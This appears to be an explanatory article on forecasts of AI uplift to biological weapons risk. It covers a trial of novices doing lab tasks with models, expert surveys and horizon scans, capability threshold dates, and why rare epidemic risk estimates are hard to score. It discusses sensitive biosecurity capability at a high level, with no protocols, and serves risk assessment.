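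The ranking of the groups is uncertain. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than 75% of cases when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers. The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they expected models to make the smallest relative difference. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that the trial's statisticians estimated when they combined all five tasks.

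Chance also affects the trial's results. Only four of the 77 novices with models finished, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecast of 27% was clearly too high. But the overall forecast that models would multiply the success rate by 2.3 may still be right, because the trial's margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

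The participants also estimated the risk for hypothetical results of a repeat trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5% of the group with the internet alone, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. So the forecasters thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, evidently because they saw obstacles that the trial didn't test.

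### What they expect from repeat trials

The median forecaster now expects 7% of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeat the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeat it in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a range too narrow for the trial to confirm. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would fall within it, and even if the true rate were 7%, that would happen less than one time in five.

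These forecasts may also be too low, because people who have just seen a result of 5.2% are likely to stay close to it. The forecasters answered before November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues published a reanalysis of the trial that traced many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give. But better advice on one of the three core tasks might not raise the total much.

Active Site calls its trial, in which 5.2% of novices with models succeeded, a baseline for later comparisons, but a repeat that found 7% would be too close to that result to show much. If 20% or 30% succeeded, forecasters would have guessed too low, after guessing too high last time.

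### Whether forecasters expect test scores too late and practical help too soon

Forecasters in the two surveys expected models to match expert virologists on written tests years later than they did, and expected models to help novices in the laboratory sooner than the evidence shows. A likely reason is that people assume a model that does well on tests will also be useful in the laboratory. Models were already outscoring virologists by the time of the second survey, which made that assumption natural.

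Two studies can't establish this as a general rule. The first clearly tested only one predicted date, for one written test. The second tested predictions about one laboratory trial, and because its 77 participants relied on much the same evidence, their shared mistake counts as only one observation. The studies also covered different questions, one about when something would happen and the other about how large an effect would be.

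Parry and colleagues give some support to the first half of the pattern, noting that benchmark scores in general have been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. The second half, that practical help arrives late, applies at most to hands-on work. On written biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models more than tripled novices' accuracy, so a forecast of a large effect there would have been right. Even for hands-on work, a single trial can't establish that practical help always arrives late, and the models used in that trial are now more than a year old.

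### Expert interviews for NTI

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, publishes predictions based on interviews instead of surveys. For Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, 21 experts described in late 2025 what they expected over roughly the next three years. Within 6 to 18 months, they expected:

- agents that are much better at running biological software and processing data
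- more reliable models for designing proteins and genomes
- automated laboratories that need fewer people, or none
- closed-loop systems, in which a computer designs an experiment, has machines carry it out and uses the result to plan the next one.

They thought that within two to five years, language models would probably manage biological research at least as well as human experts. They disagreed about what might hold progress back. Some believed enough biological data already exists and only a smarter system is missing, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete.

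The second scan, which covers events up to April 2026 with a few later additions, describes progress as largely matching expectations. Closed-loop work had already begun, and GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But automated laboratories could handle only certain kinds of work and hadn't brought the transformation some people expected. This was an early and lenient check, because only about five months had passed since the interviews and the same author wrote both scans.

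The 6-to-18-month period runs until about the middle of 2027, so most of these predictions can't be proven wrong yet. Many never could be, because terms such as "significant improvements" have no agreed measure. The prediction about expert-level research is easier to test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 that test whether agents can interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI acknowledges that models still fall short on these tasks, which cover only one part of managing research.

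### One forecaster's dates

The post *AI and Biological Risk* gives a median date for each threshold, meaning that the threshold is as likely to be reached before that date as after it.

| What models can do | Median date given in October 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts with known weapons | Already passed | OpenAI had reported some such help from o3 |
| Help novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Developers assume that models may be able to, but no laboratory trial confirms it |
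| Help experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | Leading developers have not reported it |
| Help novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast for novices looks correct if judged by developers' precautionary ratings. It was an easy forecast by that measure, because OpenAI had already given ChatGPT agent such a rating three months before the post. Nobody can yet score the forecast on whether novices actually succeed more often.

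*AI and Biological Risk* names two signs that the late-2026 threshold has been reached: leading developers report reaching it, and there is a credible report of a new biological discovery made with AI's help. Anthropic, which has said more about this than other developers, judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold. That same month, it announced an AI-assisted discovery, in which 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences and found an unusual pattern in viruses. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen replied that his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding, and outside experts called the work early and incremental, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Harmless discoveries are also weak evidence of an ability to develop weapons.

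The author chose late 2026 partly by extrapolating METR's measure of how long a software task models can complete. The author expected models to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by about April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, but on a revised scale that also raised GPT-5's value from 137 to 214 minutes. On the old scale, 12 hours would be nearer eight, so the April forecast was about right. The trend in software tasks continued, but no developer has reported the biological ability that the author expected to accompany it. That fits the pattern in the two surveys, though the late-2026 forecast isn't wrong yet, and even a good forecaster's median dates should be too early half the time.

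### Why nobody can score an estimate of epidemic risk

It may never be possible to check an estimate of epidemic risk, whereas a benchmark forecast can be checked as soon as someone runs the test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 and another gives 1.5%. If no such epidemic happens, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, so both look almost perfect even though the second estimate is five times the first.

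Waiting longer would do little to show which estimate is more accurate. The chance of ten years without the kind of epidemic being forecast is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.13. It would take almost 250 such years, at a constant annual risk, to favour it by a factor of 20. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate, but only by a factor of five.

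Even an epidemic might not settle the question, because its cause could be disputed. Both surveys asked about human-caused outbreaks, which include laboratory accidents, and scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with one.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes how past forecasters ran into the same problem. In a 2005 survey led by US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack followed, the outcome could not have shown whether that single forecast was accurate. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, pointed out in 2009 that checking rare-event predictions against the past reveals little about their accuracy.

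Righetti's own estimates have wide ranges. He multiplied six factors, from the number of people with the means and intent to the deaths an epidemic would cause. He estimated a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if models gave strong help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody added safeguards. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6% for the two cases. These figures resemble those in the Institute's 2025 survey but don't independently confirm them, because Righetti helped write that study and used survey data in his own.

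Experts and forecasters also disagree on questions that events have not settled. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results more accurately, which is a slight reason to side with them, but predicting how students will do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting whether someone will start an epidemic.

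### How to make the forecasts easier to test

Forecasters could make more predictions about the separate steps that lead to harm. A harmless trial can measure how many trained people complete a laboratory task, and a test order can show whether a DNA company's screening works. Such results could reduce disagreements about those steps, but the number of people who would attempt an attack would remain a matter of judgement because no experiment can measure it.

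Forecasting questions need stricter rules for what counts. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes a forecast that gave Anthropic a 37% chance of announcing an "ASL-3" system before the end of 2025. ASL-3 is the company's name for the level that calls for stronger protections, and Anthropic had already applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 in May. The forecasters may have doubted that applying them as a precaution counted as announcing an ASL-3 system, which a sentence in the question could have settled in advance.

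Forecasters could build a track record within a few years by predicting laboratory accidents and orders that screening companies reject, both of which are far more common than epidemics. Their accuracy on accidents might not carry over to deliberate attacks, but it would at least show which forecasters' estimates of small probabilities deserve any trust.

Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent, without waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a repeat trial finds 25% of novices succeeding with models, and an 80% chance that it finds 5%. If their risk estimates for those two results match the survey's medians of 0.7% and 0.3%, their overall estimate should be 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.38%. If they give 0.2% instead, at least one of their answers must be wrong.
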